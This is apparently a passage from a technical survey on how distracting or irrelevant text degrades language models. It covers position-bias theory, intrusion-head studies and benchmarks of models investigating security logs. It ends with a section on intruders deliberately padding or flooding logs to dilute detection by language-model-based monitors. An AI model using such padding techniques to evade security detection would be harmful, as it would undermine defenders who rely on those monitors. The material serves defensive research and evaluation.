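In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed attention without residual connections, as in the second row of the table. They proved that as layers are added, each token's representation comes to depend on the first token alone, regardless of the text. The proof relies on exponentials never being zero. Every attention weight the mask allows is therefore positive, so information from the first token can always reach later ones. Letting each token attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens slows this shift towards the first token but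 does not prevent it.

Wu and colleagues also identified an opposing effect that favours recent text. Common types of positional encoding, which mark each token's position, reduce attention to distant tokens in each layer. Over many layers, this effect competes with the growing advantage of the first token. But the theory omits the residual connections that would help preserve the last token, and it predicts a complete collapse in very deep models that researchers do not observe.

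Chowdhury added the residual connection and studied models with random weights, before any training. In such a model, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is nearly uniform, as in the four-token example. For a long text, let *x* be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With *H* layers of attention and no residual connection, its influence on the last token is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

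With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere, so no position has an advantage. With more layers, it rises steeply towards the start. The residual connection adds a spike at the last token, of size $(1-\alpha)^H$, where $\alpha$ is the weight each layer gives to attention.

Chowdhury tested this theory on an untrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, by measuring how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens altered the output. The predicted and measured rankings of the positions had a correlation of 0.99. Removing the positional encoding barely changed the ranking, and two untrained GPT-2 models showed the same U-shaped pattern.

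*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, by Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption that every layer mixes attention's output with the residual connection in the same proportion. The researchers measured how strongly attention changes the representation in each layer of a trained model and used this to calculate each position's influence. They also proved that a residual connection alone does not prevent a collapse onto the first token. Under certain assumptions, the collapse is avoided only if the sum of the weights the layers give to attention stays bounded as layers are added. Any fixed mixture, such as half and half, therefore collapses eventually.

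The tests covered ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, mostly on texts of 256 tokens. The error in a predicted profile was the average distance that influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of models and text collections, the average error was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the half-and-half mixture, and 0.09 with the measured strengths.

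Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory by strengthening or weakening attention in six of the models, and it correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and the residual connection helps to set the profile in trained models. The four-token example includes the right components, but in the wrong proportions for deep models.

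### Does a bias present before training explain trained models?

Chowdhury argues that training does not remove the U. The most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential ones in the untrained Qwen2-0.5B, and about 1,000 times in the fully trained version. Chowdhury's explanation is that when tokens in the middle have little effect on the output, training is slow to correct how the model uses them. In a run of 100 training steps, the middle positions never became as influential as those at the ends.

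But the U may have different causes before and after training. The last few words of a text usually reveal most about the next word, so training rewards a model for favouring recent text, whatever its design. Herasimchyk and colleagues obtained a close fit, but they measured the mixing strengths in trained models, so the fit does not show whether the U after training comes from the design or the training. Chowdhury made this objection to an earlier version of their work. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train the same design on texts with the useful information in different places.

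The larger gap is that neither paper connects influence with success at finding information, as both acknowledge. The trained model had a deeper trough in influence than the untrained one, yet an untrained model cannot answer any question, wherever the evidence is. On short inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only about 2 points with the position of the evidence.

One of Chowdhury's tests suggests why the two can diverge. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model's influence profile had sharp peaks where the excerpts met, including in the middle of the input, while the untrained model's profile had none. Training had made the model respond to particular places, even though its average profile was still U-shaped. A model could learn to respond to a relevant fact in the middle in the same way.

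The theory of untrained models also does not predict how the bias changes with length. Chowdhury's formula depends only on relative position, so it gives the same curve for short and long texts. It therefore cannot explain why the U-shaped curve that Veseli and colleagues observed became a slope in longer inputs. The cause may be the positional encoding or the text lengths used in training, neither of which the formula includes.

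A built-in bias is therefore best understood as a disadvantage that training has to overcome. That would fit the finding that small models show position bias more clearly than strong ones. A security team cannot predict from the built-in bias alone how well a particular model will use an event in the middle of a log.

### Attention heads that react to unrelated text

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, released in November 2026, Kukreja and colleagues compared the internal calculations of five models with and without an unrelated text before the question. Four had 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B), and the fifth was GPT-2 XL, a smaller model from 2019. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

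Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score. In the running example, "The capital of Germany is", the sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. If the other scores had stayed the same, the odds of "Berlin" would have fallen to about a third of what they were. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, but the word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

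The other answers' scores can change too, so the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer is more informative than its own score. The table gives the average changes in the lead and the right answer's score over the test questions.

| Model | Short sentence: score | Short sentence: lead | 100-token paragraph: score | 100-token paragraph: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
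| Mistral 7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

The paragraph reduced the right answer's lead over its strongest rival in every model. The short sentence reduced the lead in four models and increased it in Qwen2.5. In Llama and Mistral, the short sentence also lowered the rival's score, which offset most of the right answer's loss, so the fall in the right answer's score alone exaggerates the harm.

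Kukreja and colleagues then looked for where the calculation goes wrong. Early on, a model adds associated facts to the representation of a word such as "Germany". The unrelated text left this step essentially unchanged. The model also added associations to the unrelated words, such as "Computers", and certain heads copied some of that content to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Other heads, which attend to text that could answer the question, gave the unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the text.

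So the model still had the facts about Germany, and its answer-seeking heads were mostly attending to the right information. To find where the support for "Berlin" was lost, the researchers gave each attention head an intrusion score, equal to its attention to the unrelated text multiplied by the fall in its direct contribution to the right answer. The highest-scoring heads, which they call intrusion heads, are mostly in the last third of the model's layers.

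These heads added content associated with the unrelated text, which raised the scores of words such as "Computers" but hardly lowered the score of "Berlin" directly. In GPT-2 XL, the heads' contribution to the right answer fell by 2.95. Only 0.04 of this drop came from the unrelated sentence, and nearly all the rest came from weaker contributions from the question.

To test whether these heads contribute to the loss in score, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of twenty of them at the last position with the same heads' outputs from a run without the unrelated text. With the long paragraph, this restored 22% to 74% of the lost score, depending on the model. Replacing twenty random heads restored at most 4%. The intrusion heads therefore cause part of the loss, but in four of the five models about two thirds or more of it remained.

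It is less clear that the text's irrelevance weakens the heads' support for the right answer. When the researchers compared the unrelated text with neutral filler of the same length, instead of with no text, the heads still promoted words from the unrelated text, but much of the fall in their support for the right answer disappeared. This suggests that almost any text before the question may weaken that support.

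The harm also levelled off after about 50 tokens of unrelated text, in tests with up to 300, and was about the same whether that text came before, after or in the middle of the question. The study therefore explains how a sentence or a paragraph can disturb an answer, but it offers little evidence about what happens when an input grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000.

### Undoing the damage

Kukreja and colleagues tried two repairs on the arithmetic problems of GSM-IC and GSM-DC, on HotpotQA, and on PubMedQA's questions about medical abstracts. They left GPT-2 XL out of these tests. They measured recovery as the percentage of lost accuracy that a repair restored.

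The first repair was an oracle, meaning it used information unavailable in practice. For each token of the answer, the researchers ran the model again without the distractors and copied its internal state at the last position into the distracted run. This recovered 97.6% of the loss on average. Such a high recovery is not very surprising, because they copied the state just before the last two layers, when the model had nearly finished computing its next token. The result shows that the last layers can still produce the right answer from a clean state, but it does little to explain how the state became corrupted.

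The second repair doesn't require a clean run. After excluding heads that help retrieve evidence, the researchers chose about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of each model's heads, and stopped the last position from attending to the context through them. This recovered 57% of the loss on average. Masking the top twenty heads without that exclusion recovered only 30.5%, probably because some of them also attend to useful text.

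The table shows the accuracy on HotpotQA with two supporting passages and eight irrelevant paragraphs.

| Model | No distractors | Eight distractors | Clean state copied in | About ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 18% | 62% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 24% | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 22% | 52% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 42% | 18% | 42% | 38% |

These gains are large, but the mask did not work consistently. With four irrelevant paragraphs instead of eight, it raised scores by no more than 4 points in any model and lowered Qwen2.5's score by 4 points. On PubMedQA, it made no difference to three of the four models when there were two irrelevant abstracts, although it helped when there were four abstracts. The paper also gives two averages for PubMedQA, 63.3% in the main text and 45.3% in an appendix. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average from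 57% to about 52%.

The choice of heads was more stable than the results. When the researchers identified the top ten heads separately for each task, at least nine matched the ten found with simple factual questions. This strongly suggests that the same parts of a model react to irrelevant text in different tasks. But training a model as an assistant seems to change which parts react. The top-twenty lists for Llama 3.1 8B and its assistant version had an overlap score of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical lists. Anyone using the mask in a log investigator would have to identify the heads again for that model.

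Another obstacle to using the mask on logs is that it requires specifying which part of the input is context but does not separate relevant context from irrelevant context. In a test that placed both an unrelated text and a sentence containing the answer before the same question, blocking the selected heads from attending to either one lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. To block only the unrelated events in a log, an investigator would first have to identify them, which is much of its task.

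### Where the explanations agree, and what they leave out

All these accounts describe how a model can fail to use information that is still in its input. In all of them, attention to one part of a text leaves less for the rest. But the study of intrusion heads shows that an unrelated sentence does not always draw attention away from useful information. In Llama and Mistral, the sentence took about 9% to 10% of these heads' attention, nearly all of it from a marker at the start of the text that contains nothing about the question. The heads' support for the right answer fell mainly because the content they read at the last position had changed. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the unrelated sentence took substantial attention away from the question.

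The accounts also differ on how much it matters whether irrelevant text resembles the evidence. In the attention-share formula, a hard distractor does far more harm than filler. Kukreja and colleagues found that intrusion heads reacted to unrelated sentences whether they concerned physics, another country or the same country. Both can be true. Any text may slightly disturb the last steps of an answer, while competition from similar text makes the evidence harder to find in a long input.

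None of these explanations fully accounts for the results of Du and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell even when the added text was blank or hidden from attention. Hidden tokens cannot reduce the evidence's share of attention, and attention heads cannot copy anything from them. They are also left out of the averages that give the first token its advantage. Distance is the remaining explanation, because a positional encoding can lower the attention score of evidence further from the question. Wu and colleagues and Herasimchyk and colleagues both include this effect in their theories, but neither tested it on hidden text.

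Distance cannot explain the harm from blank spaces at the front of the input, because the evidence was still next to the question. The model could attend to those spaces, so they may have taken attention from the evidence. The formula suggests that this effect would be small if spaces scored as low as other filler. With 30,000 spaces, 125 tokens of evidence and a lead of 8.5, the evidence would keep 95% of the attention. With a lead of 5, it would keep 38%. Gao and colleagues did not measure spaces. Another possibility, suggested by the neutral-filler comparison in Kukreja and colleagues, is that almost any kind of text weakens support for the answer.

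If distance alone does harm, log lines that a model ignores completely could still hurt its performance by separating two traces of the same intrusion. The attention-share formula would not capture this effect, because lines with no attention weight do not change the result.

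## Benchmarks of models on noisy security logs

The experiments described so far used word problems, encyclopedia passages and essays. Five recent benchmarks test models on records of simulated or rehearsed intrusions. The first section took examples from two of them, AuditBench (Anand and colleagues) and ExCyTIn-Bench (Wu and colleagues). The other three are *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), and SIABench, from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026).

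| Benchmark | Material | Task | Help the model gets | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Log chunks, many covering only 20 seconds | Judge an alert or find one kind of attack step | A definition of what to look for | Depends on the task |
| HIDBench | 481 to 121,263 events per set | Name the malicious processes, files and addresses | A log cut to the time around a known attack | Depends on the set |
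| SIABench | Files from 25 incidents | Answer about nine questions per incident | Suggested tools and leading questions | 8 of 25 incidents fully solved |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A database of 57 log tables | Answer one question about an attack | A starting alert and often a time | Average reward of 0.606 out of 1 |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A database of 75,000 to 135,000 records | Flag every malicious event | No questions or hints | 3.8% of malicious events found |

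The benchmarks use different scales, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. The lowest score comes from the benchmark that gives models the least help, but that benchmark also differs from the others in its attacks, labels and required answers.

### False alarms on short stretches of log

AuditBench has 51 scenarios: 36 contain an attack and 15 contain only harmless activity. Anand and colleagues recorded 25 of them on their own virtual machines and took the other 26 from OpTC, a public collection of logs from DARPA, the US military's research agency. One task is to decide whether an alert is genuine. The other three are to find the steps an intruder takes to keep access to a machine (persistence), move to another machine (lateral movement) or copy data out (exfiltration).

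The table gives results on the OpTC logs. All five models recognized all five genuine alerts, so the first column shows only how many harmless chunks they flagged. The other columns give the attack steps found, then the number of false alarms.

| Model | Harmless chunks flagged | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 of 145 (8%) | 1 of 19; 3 false | 3 of 4; 3 false | 2 of 2; 0 false |
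| GPT-5 mini | 12 of 145 (8%) | 3 of 19; 12 false | 3 of 4; 7 false | 2 of 2; 0 false |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 of 145 (17%) | 1 of 19; 15 false | 2 of 4; 18 false | 2 of 2; 4 false |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 115 of 145 (79%) | 7 of 19; 30 false | 3 of 4; 22 false | 2 of 2; 10 false |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 of 145 (80%) | 6 of 19; 33 false | 4 of 4; 34 false | 2 of 2; 22 false |

The two Gemini models called about four fifths of the harmless chunks malicious, so their perfect record on genuine alerts is weak evidence that they can tell the two apart. The false positive rates on the other tasks are tiny because the denominator is every line in the log. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34 false alarms about persistence are 0.05% of 64,234 lines, but those lines cover only eight minutes of activity, so an analyst would get about four false alarms a minute.

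Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models' written explanations relied heavily on names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs" or a script called "invis.vbs", and in 17 they cited the sequence of events. These harmless events acted as hard distractors. Whether four of the 19 were false alarms is debatable, because they involved security-relevant actions, such as disabling integrity checks, that another team might reasonably want to hear about.

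The models also missed attacks, in some cases because they underrated the right event rather than overlooking it among the others. They rated each finding as low, medium or high suspicion, and the main results count only the high ratings. One lateral movement attack was available as a raw log. Four of the five models missed it by this standard, but all four had rated it medium. On the condensed logs, counting medium ratings as well raised the number of lateral movement steps that GPT-5 found from 2 to 9 of 24.

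The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. A second version of the prompt defined each task more precisely, gave examples and ruled out some common false alarms. It raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score for persistence from 0.12 to 0.58, mostly by reducing false alarms. Part of that gain may not carry over to new logs, because the researchers revised the prompts after seeing errors on some of the benchmark's scenarios.

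### Longer chunks and condensed logs

If long inputs distract a model, it should find fewer attacks as the chunks grow. Anand and colleagues tested this with the two Gemini models, whose context windows hold a million tokens. The table gives the number of attacks found, out of five, in the condensed logs from the researchers' own machines.

| Model and task | 200 lines | 400 lines | 800 lines | 1,600 lines |
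|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, persistence | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pro, persistence | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flash, lateral movement | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pro, lateral movement | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flash, exfiltration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Pro, exfiltration | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers describe performance as fairly stable across chunk sizes, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall for persistence fell from 100% to 60% as the chunks grew from 200 to 800 lines, which looks like distraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such decline on the same logs.

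Flash's decline is weak evidence, though, because the five persistence logs were short. They had between 140 and 437 condensed lines, so each fitted into one 800-line chunk, and the 800-line and 1,600-line settings gave the model identical inputs. Moving from 400 to 800 lines changed the input for only one of the five attacks, so the fall from four to three came either from that attack or from chance variation between runs.

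Both models did worse on exfiltration with chunks either shorter or longer than the default, which doesn't fit an explanation based on length. The same thing happened with raw logs, where both found all four attacks at the default size but only two at every other size. Small chunks may have separated events that belong together, but that doesn't explain the poor results with large ones. If the researchers revised their prompts while using the default size, the prompts may have suited that size better than the others.

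Longer chunks also reduced false alarms about lateral movement, from 25 to 6 for Flash and from 17 to 2 for Pro, perhaps partly because a model that reads the log in fewer calls has fewer chances to report something. On the alert task, the share of harmless chunks that Flash flagged rose from 67% to 100%, but the number it flagged fell from 26 to 7 because there were fewer chunks.

Anand and colleagues also compared raw and condensed logs in the Linux scenarios, where the raw logs were small enough to read. Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with condensed logs on all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with raw logs on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. It found all five persistence attacks in the raw logs with no false alarms, but found only four in the condensed logs and raised eight false alarms. The other three models had mixed results.

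If redundant lines were the main problem, condensing the log should have helped every model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of redundant lines, because condensing also changes the format and can drop details that a model might use. A condensed line also takes up about two and a half times as many tokens as a raw one, so the input shrinks proportionally less than the number of lines.

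### Rare attacks and noisy backgrounds

HIDBench covers a wider range of backgrounds. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on nine sets of logs, six of which come from two DARPA exercises, E3 and E5, in which a team of testers attacked monitored machines.

The researchers looked up when each attack took place and kept the log for that period, plus an equal period before and after it. The model first picked out suspicious commands. A program then added the processes, files and connections linked to those commands and shuffled this extract to reduce position bias. The model used the extract to reconstruct the attack. A real investigator would not know in advance which period to keep, so the benchmark tests whether a model can judge a suspicious period, but not whether it can find one.

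The table gives each set's size and the average precision of the nine models, calculated from their individual results.

| Set | Events | Malicious events | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 39,198 | 52 | 0.72 |
| E3 THEIA | 121,263 | 64 | 0.78 |
| E3 TRACE | 106,395 | 4 | 1.00 |
| E5 CADETS | 83,323 | 18 | 0.13 |
| E5 THEIA | 112,741 | 56 | 0.07 |
| E5 TRACE | 61,892 | 3 | 0.25 |

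Precision fell sharply on the E5 logs, to an average of 0.15 across the three sets. (The paper's text gives 0.614, but no E5 set averaged more than 0.25.) Sun and colleagues describe the E5 logs as noisier and the attacks in them as more ambiguous. Size does not explain the drop, because the E5 versions of THEIA and TRACE are smaller than the E3 versions.

The rarity of malicious events does not explain why some sets were harder than others either. E3 TRACE was the easiest set, although only 0.004% of its events were malicious. In the remaining three sets, which come from a simulated company network, 3% to 6% of events were malicious, yet average precision was only 0.51 to 0.74. A few conspicuous malicious events in a huge log can evidently be easier to identify than many ambiguous ones in a small log.

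The count of four malicious events in E3 TRACE may be wrong. Sun and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. If there were only four events to find, a model that found any of them and raised no false alarms could score only about 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 or 1.00, but eight of the nine models scored 0.98. The scoring must have used more than four malicious items, so attacks may have made up more than 0.004% of this set.

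The paper does not report recall, but the MCC makes it possible to estimate it. When attacks are rare,

$$\text{MCC} \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{\text{MCC}^2}{\text{precision}}$$

On E3 THEIA, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 0.857 and an MCC of 0.283. It therefore detected 6 of the 64 malicious events, a recall of about 9%.

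The same calculation shows that each of the nine models found 3 to 6 of 64 malicious events on E3 THEIA and roughly 1 to 4 of 56 on E5 THEIA, so recall was very low on both and fell only a little. False alarms increased far more, from at most 4 per model on E3 to between 15 and about 440 on E5. On E5 TRACE, every model found all three malicious events, and the low precision came from only 3 to 12 false alarms. The sharp drop in precision therefore mostly reflects harmless events that the models mistook for malicious ones, and is weak evidence on whether noise made them overlook the real traces.

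Sun and colleagues cite two detectors that do not use language models and also did worse on the E5 logs than on E3. Average precision fell from 0.66 on E3 to 0.43 on E5 for Orthrus, and from 0.85 to 0.12 for Velox. These detectors first learn from attack-free logs of the same machines, so their scores are not directly comparable with the language models'. But the decline suggests that something in the logs or their labels makes E5 hard for any detector, whether or not it can be distracted as a language model can.

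### Agents that search a database

ExCyTIn-Bench comes closest to a controlled test of how surrounding material affects models. Its 589 test questions concern eight attacks on a fictional company. Each question starts from one alert and asks for a detail, such as an account identifier, connected with another alert. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582.

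In a separate test, Wu and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed which logs the agent could search. The database held the alerts that security software had raised, the raw logs, or both. It covered either the period of one incident or the whole 44 days. The table gives GPT-4o's average reward.

| Database contents | One incident | All 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |
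| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |

Adding the raw logs to the alerts cut the reward by more than two fifths, even though all the alerts were still there. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to unrelated noise. They had built the questions from the alert tables, so the raw logs were mostly unnecessary for answering them.

But the agent has a limited number of steps to discover which tables exist and what their columns mean, and it doesn't read the whole database. Extra tables give it more places to look, so it can run out of steps before reaching the answer even if nothing it has read distracts it. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated with the reward at 0.86, which suggests that skill at writing queries accounts for much of the difference in their rewards.

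Extending the database from one incident to 44 days did less harm. Wu and colleagues point out that the questions often mention a time, which an agent can use to exclude events from other times. Filtering by time would not remove irrelevant events recorded during the attack.

The Cyber Defense Benchmark gives an agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records without a specific question to answer. The agent has to submit the exact timestamps of the malicious records. The attacks are recordings of 106 real attack procedures, combined into simulated campaigns. A program shifts the times and disguises the names in the recordings, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

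Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) reached it in none.

Finding half the events in five categories but only 3.8% overall suggests that a few categories contain most of the events. The labels come from Sigma rules, a public format for describing suspicious log entries. One action by an intruder can leave many entries that match a rule, so an agent that identified the action but submitted only one or two of the matching entries' timestamps could understand the attack fairly well and still score badly. A security team may care more about how many actions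 the agent identified than how many matching entries it found.

The benchmark's makers also have a commercial interest in the result. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* identifies Ambuj Kumar, one of the three authors, as chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work. Low scores for general-purpose models help make the case for a specialized product. Simbian later tested more models, including Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude Opus 4.6 still scored highest. Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events in that round, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

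SIABench focuses less on logs than the other benchmarks do. Its 25 incidents come from training platforms for junior analysts, and the evidence is mainly network recordings, copies of a computer's memory and suspicious files. The agent runs forensic tools on this evidence and answers questions about each incident, 229 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident but fully solved only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and fully solved 5.

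Jajodia and colleagues say both models failed mainly because of incorrect commands and early mistakes that made later questions unanswerable. An agent that fails to extract a malicious file from a network recording, for instance, can't answer any question about that file. Weaker models also investigated superficially. Asked who had scanned the network, they picked the address that had sent the most packets, while stronger models looked for the pattern of a scan. The weaker models' method would wrongly identify a harmless machine as the scanner if it had sent the most packets.

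One SIABench experiment does vary how much text the model reads. Normally, a second call to the model summarizes each tool's output before the agent sees it. The researchers ran GPT-5 with and without this step, and the full output fit in its context window in every case.

| Evidence | With summaries | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| Memory copies | 76.3% | 64.9% |
| Network recordings | 88.4% | 82.1% |
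| Suspicious files | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Emails, logs and other items | 80.5% | 81.0% |

Summaries helped with memory copies and network recordings, which produce very long outputs, and made almost no difference to other kinds of evidence. Distraction by irrelevant output would explain this, but so could an effect of length alone, like the one Du and colleagues found with blank space, or a benefit of examining the output twice. Only seven incidents include memory copies and eight include network recordings, so a few answers could account for much of the gain.

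### Newer models on a different benchmark

None of these five papers tested a model from the second half of 2026. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) has the most recent comparable results. It used BOTS v1, an older competition for security analysts with 31 scored questions about two attacks, one on a website and one with ransomware. An agent searches the logs with Splunk, a widely used log search program. For 23 of the questions, it also gets the answers to relevant earlier questions. On any question, it gets a hint after each wrong answer.

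The table shows the share of the competition's points that each model earned, first in two control tests without the tools and logs, and then with them.

| Model | Question only | Question and earlier answers only | With tools and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
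| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Three models earned at least half the points without seeing any log entries. The dataset dates from 2017 and its answers are public, so these models had probably been trained on some of the answers. Claude Fable 5's score is the most informative of the high scores because the model earned 88% with the logs and only 20% without them. At least some models from mid-2026 can therefore find specific facts in realistic logs when asked specific questions.

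More searching did not produce better answers. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged between six and seven tool calls per question. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 48 and scored 73.0%, and doubling its budget raised the score by less than a point. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra calls often came after an agent had already missed the key field. Many searches also fill the context window with results, which could distract a model, but the experiment doesn't show whether heavy searching caused models to get lost or resulted from it.

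The results also varied between runs. When the researchers retested the three GPT-5.6 models later in July, after their account's verification status changed, each model scored 12 to 14 points lower. The researchers could not establish the cause. Differences of a few points between models on any of these benchmarks deserve little weight.

These scores are consistent with the 3.8% on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, because answering a question about a known attack is much easier than finding every trace of an unknown one. Newer models might also be far better at finding those traces, but BOTS v1 does not test this.

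### Why low scores do not prove distraction

An investigator can be marked as missing an attack event for several reasons. Its queries may never return the event. It may read the event but overlook it among the others. It may notice the event and judge it harmless, as four models did with the lateral movement attack in AuditBench. Or it may report the attack correctly but lose the point because the label covers a different log line. Only overlooking the event is clearly distraction, although misleading context could contribute to judging it harmless.

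Log benchmarks mix these failures together because several things change from one set of logs to the next. The E5 logs differ from the E3 logs in both background activity and how well the attackers hid. An agent's score depends on its queries as well as its judgement. Labelling rules also differ. HIDBench labels activity as malicious only if DARPA's official account of the attack supports it, so flagging a related but undocumented process counts as a false alarm. Other researchers label everything connected with a documented process as malicious, which would turn some of those false alarms into correct detections.

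Anand et al. and Sun et al. both trimmed most of their attack logs to windows around known attacks, which removed most of the irrelevant material an investigator would face. Their results may therefore understate how much a full log would distract a model. The false alarms and missed events they did record may also have causes other than distraction.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

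A better test would keep the attack the same and change only the events around it, as the experiments on word problems do. Researchers would record an attack once and merge its events into several background logs in timestamp order. The background logs would come from machines that nobody had attacked, so every added event would be harmless.

| Version of the log | Compare with | What the difference measures |
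|---|---|---|
| A. Attack and a short background | – | Starting point |
| B. A plus routine events unlike the attack | A | Effect of more text |
| C. A plus lookalike events, to the same length as B | B | Effect of resemblance |
| D. C with a better-hidden version of the attack | C | Effect of subtlety |

For a model that reads the log directly, a fall in recall from version A to B or from B to C would be good evidence that the added events caused the failures. Version D would need a new recording, because hiding an attack changes the events it leaves.

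An agent that searches a database requires one more measurement: which attack events its queries returned. Its recall is then the product of two shares,

$$\text{recall} = \text{share of attack events retrieved} \times \text{share of retrieved attack events flagged}$$

Suppose two agents both find 60% of attack events in version A and 30% in version C. The first retrieves 90% of the attack events in version A but only 45% in version C, and flags two thirds of those it retrieves in both versions, so its problem is searching. The second retrieves 90% in both versions, but the share of those it flags falls from two thirds to one third, so the lookalikes affect its judgement. The two agents would get the same score on any of the benchmarks above, although the first needs better queries and the second needs fewer lookalikes in its results.

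As a further check, the researchers could give the model a fixed set of search results containing every attack event, instead of relying on the agent's queries. They would also have to score the intruder's actions rather than individual log lines, so that an action with fifty log entries counted only once. Asking the same questions without the logs would show which answers the model already knew.

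The test would need many more attacks than AuditBench, where missing one of the five changes recall by 20 points. Using the same attacks in each version of the log would make smaller effects detectable. For example, out of 100 attacks, a model might miss ten in the longer log that it found in the shorter one, and find two that it had missed. If the extra length had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

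Much of the material already exists. Anand and colleagues have published their logs, labels and model outputs, and Wu and colleagues' environment can run the same questions against different sets of tables. Researchers would mainly have to add matched backgrounds and record what each query returned.

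## Evidence on deliberate padding by an intruder

The irrelevant events in the benchmarks above came from ordinary users and software. An intruder can choose which events to add, so those results may understate the harm from padding. They may also overstate it, because added events can give the intruder away. Two studies tested deliberate padding, one with a small text classifier and the other with a reasoning model that read only what a filter passed on. Both used recorded datasets, so neither shows what intruders do in practice.

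### Flooding before language models

Security teams had more alarms than they could check long before anyone used language models. Stefan Axelsson explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that attacks are so rare among recorded events that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

Attackers can deliberately make this worse. A program called Stick, released in 2001, sent network traffic that matched the rules of Snort, a widely used detector, setting off alarms about attacks that were not happening. Such a flood can overload the detector or exhaust the people who read its alarms. A language model can read far more alarms than a person can, but the flood may make it judge each event less accurately.

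### A classifier with harmless lines added

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of dilution directly in *NLLog*. Their system, also called NLLog, classifies stretches of log, called sessions, as normal or anomalous. Fixed rules rewrite each log line as a short English sentence, and a language model with 22 million parameters converts the sentence into a list of 384 numbers (an embedding). NLLog averages these lists over the session, giving more weight to lines with rare words, and a separate classifier uses the average to label the session. No part of the system writes out a chain of reasoning.

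The researchers added harmless lines to the anomalous sessions of two public datasets. HDFS comes from a file system spread over many machines, and its sessions average 19 lines. BGL comes from a supercomputer, and its sessions have 100 lines. With 50% padding, which adds about ten lines to an average HDFS session, recall on HDFS fell from 100% to 93.5%. On BGL, recall started at about 96% and stayed above 92%.

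The researchers padded only the anomalous sessions, and the false positive rate depends on the normal ones. The rate on HDFS therefore stayed at about 0.01%, which is little evidence of how padding affects false alarms.

NLLog also gives the analyst a ranked list of the lines that most influenced its verdict. The table shows how often the top 15 lines for an anomalous BGL session included at least one line related to the anomaly.

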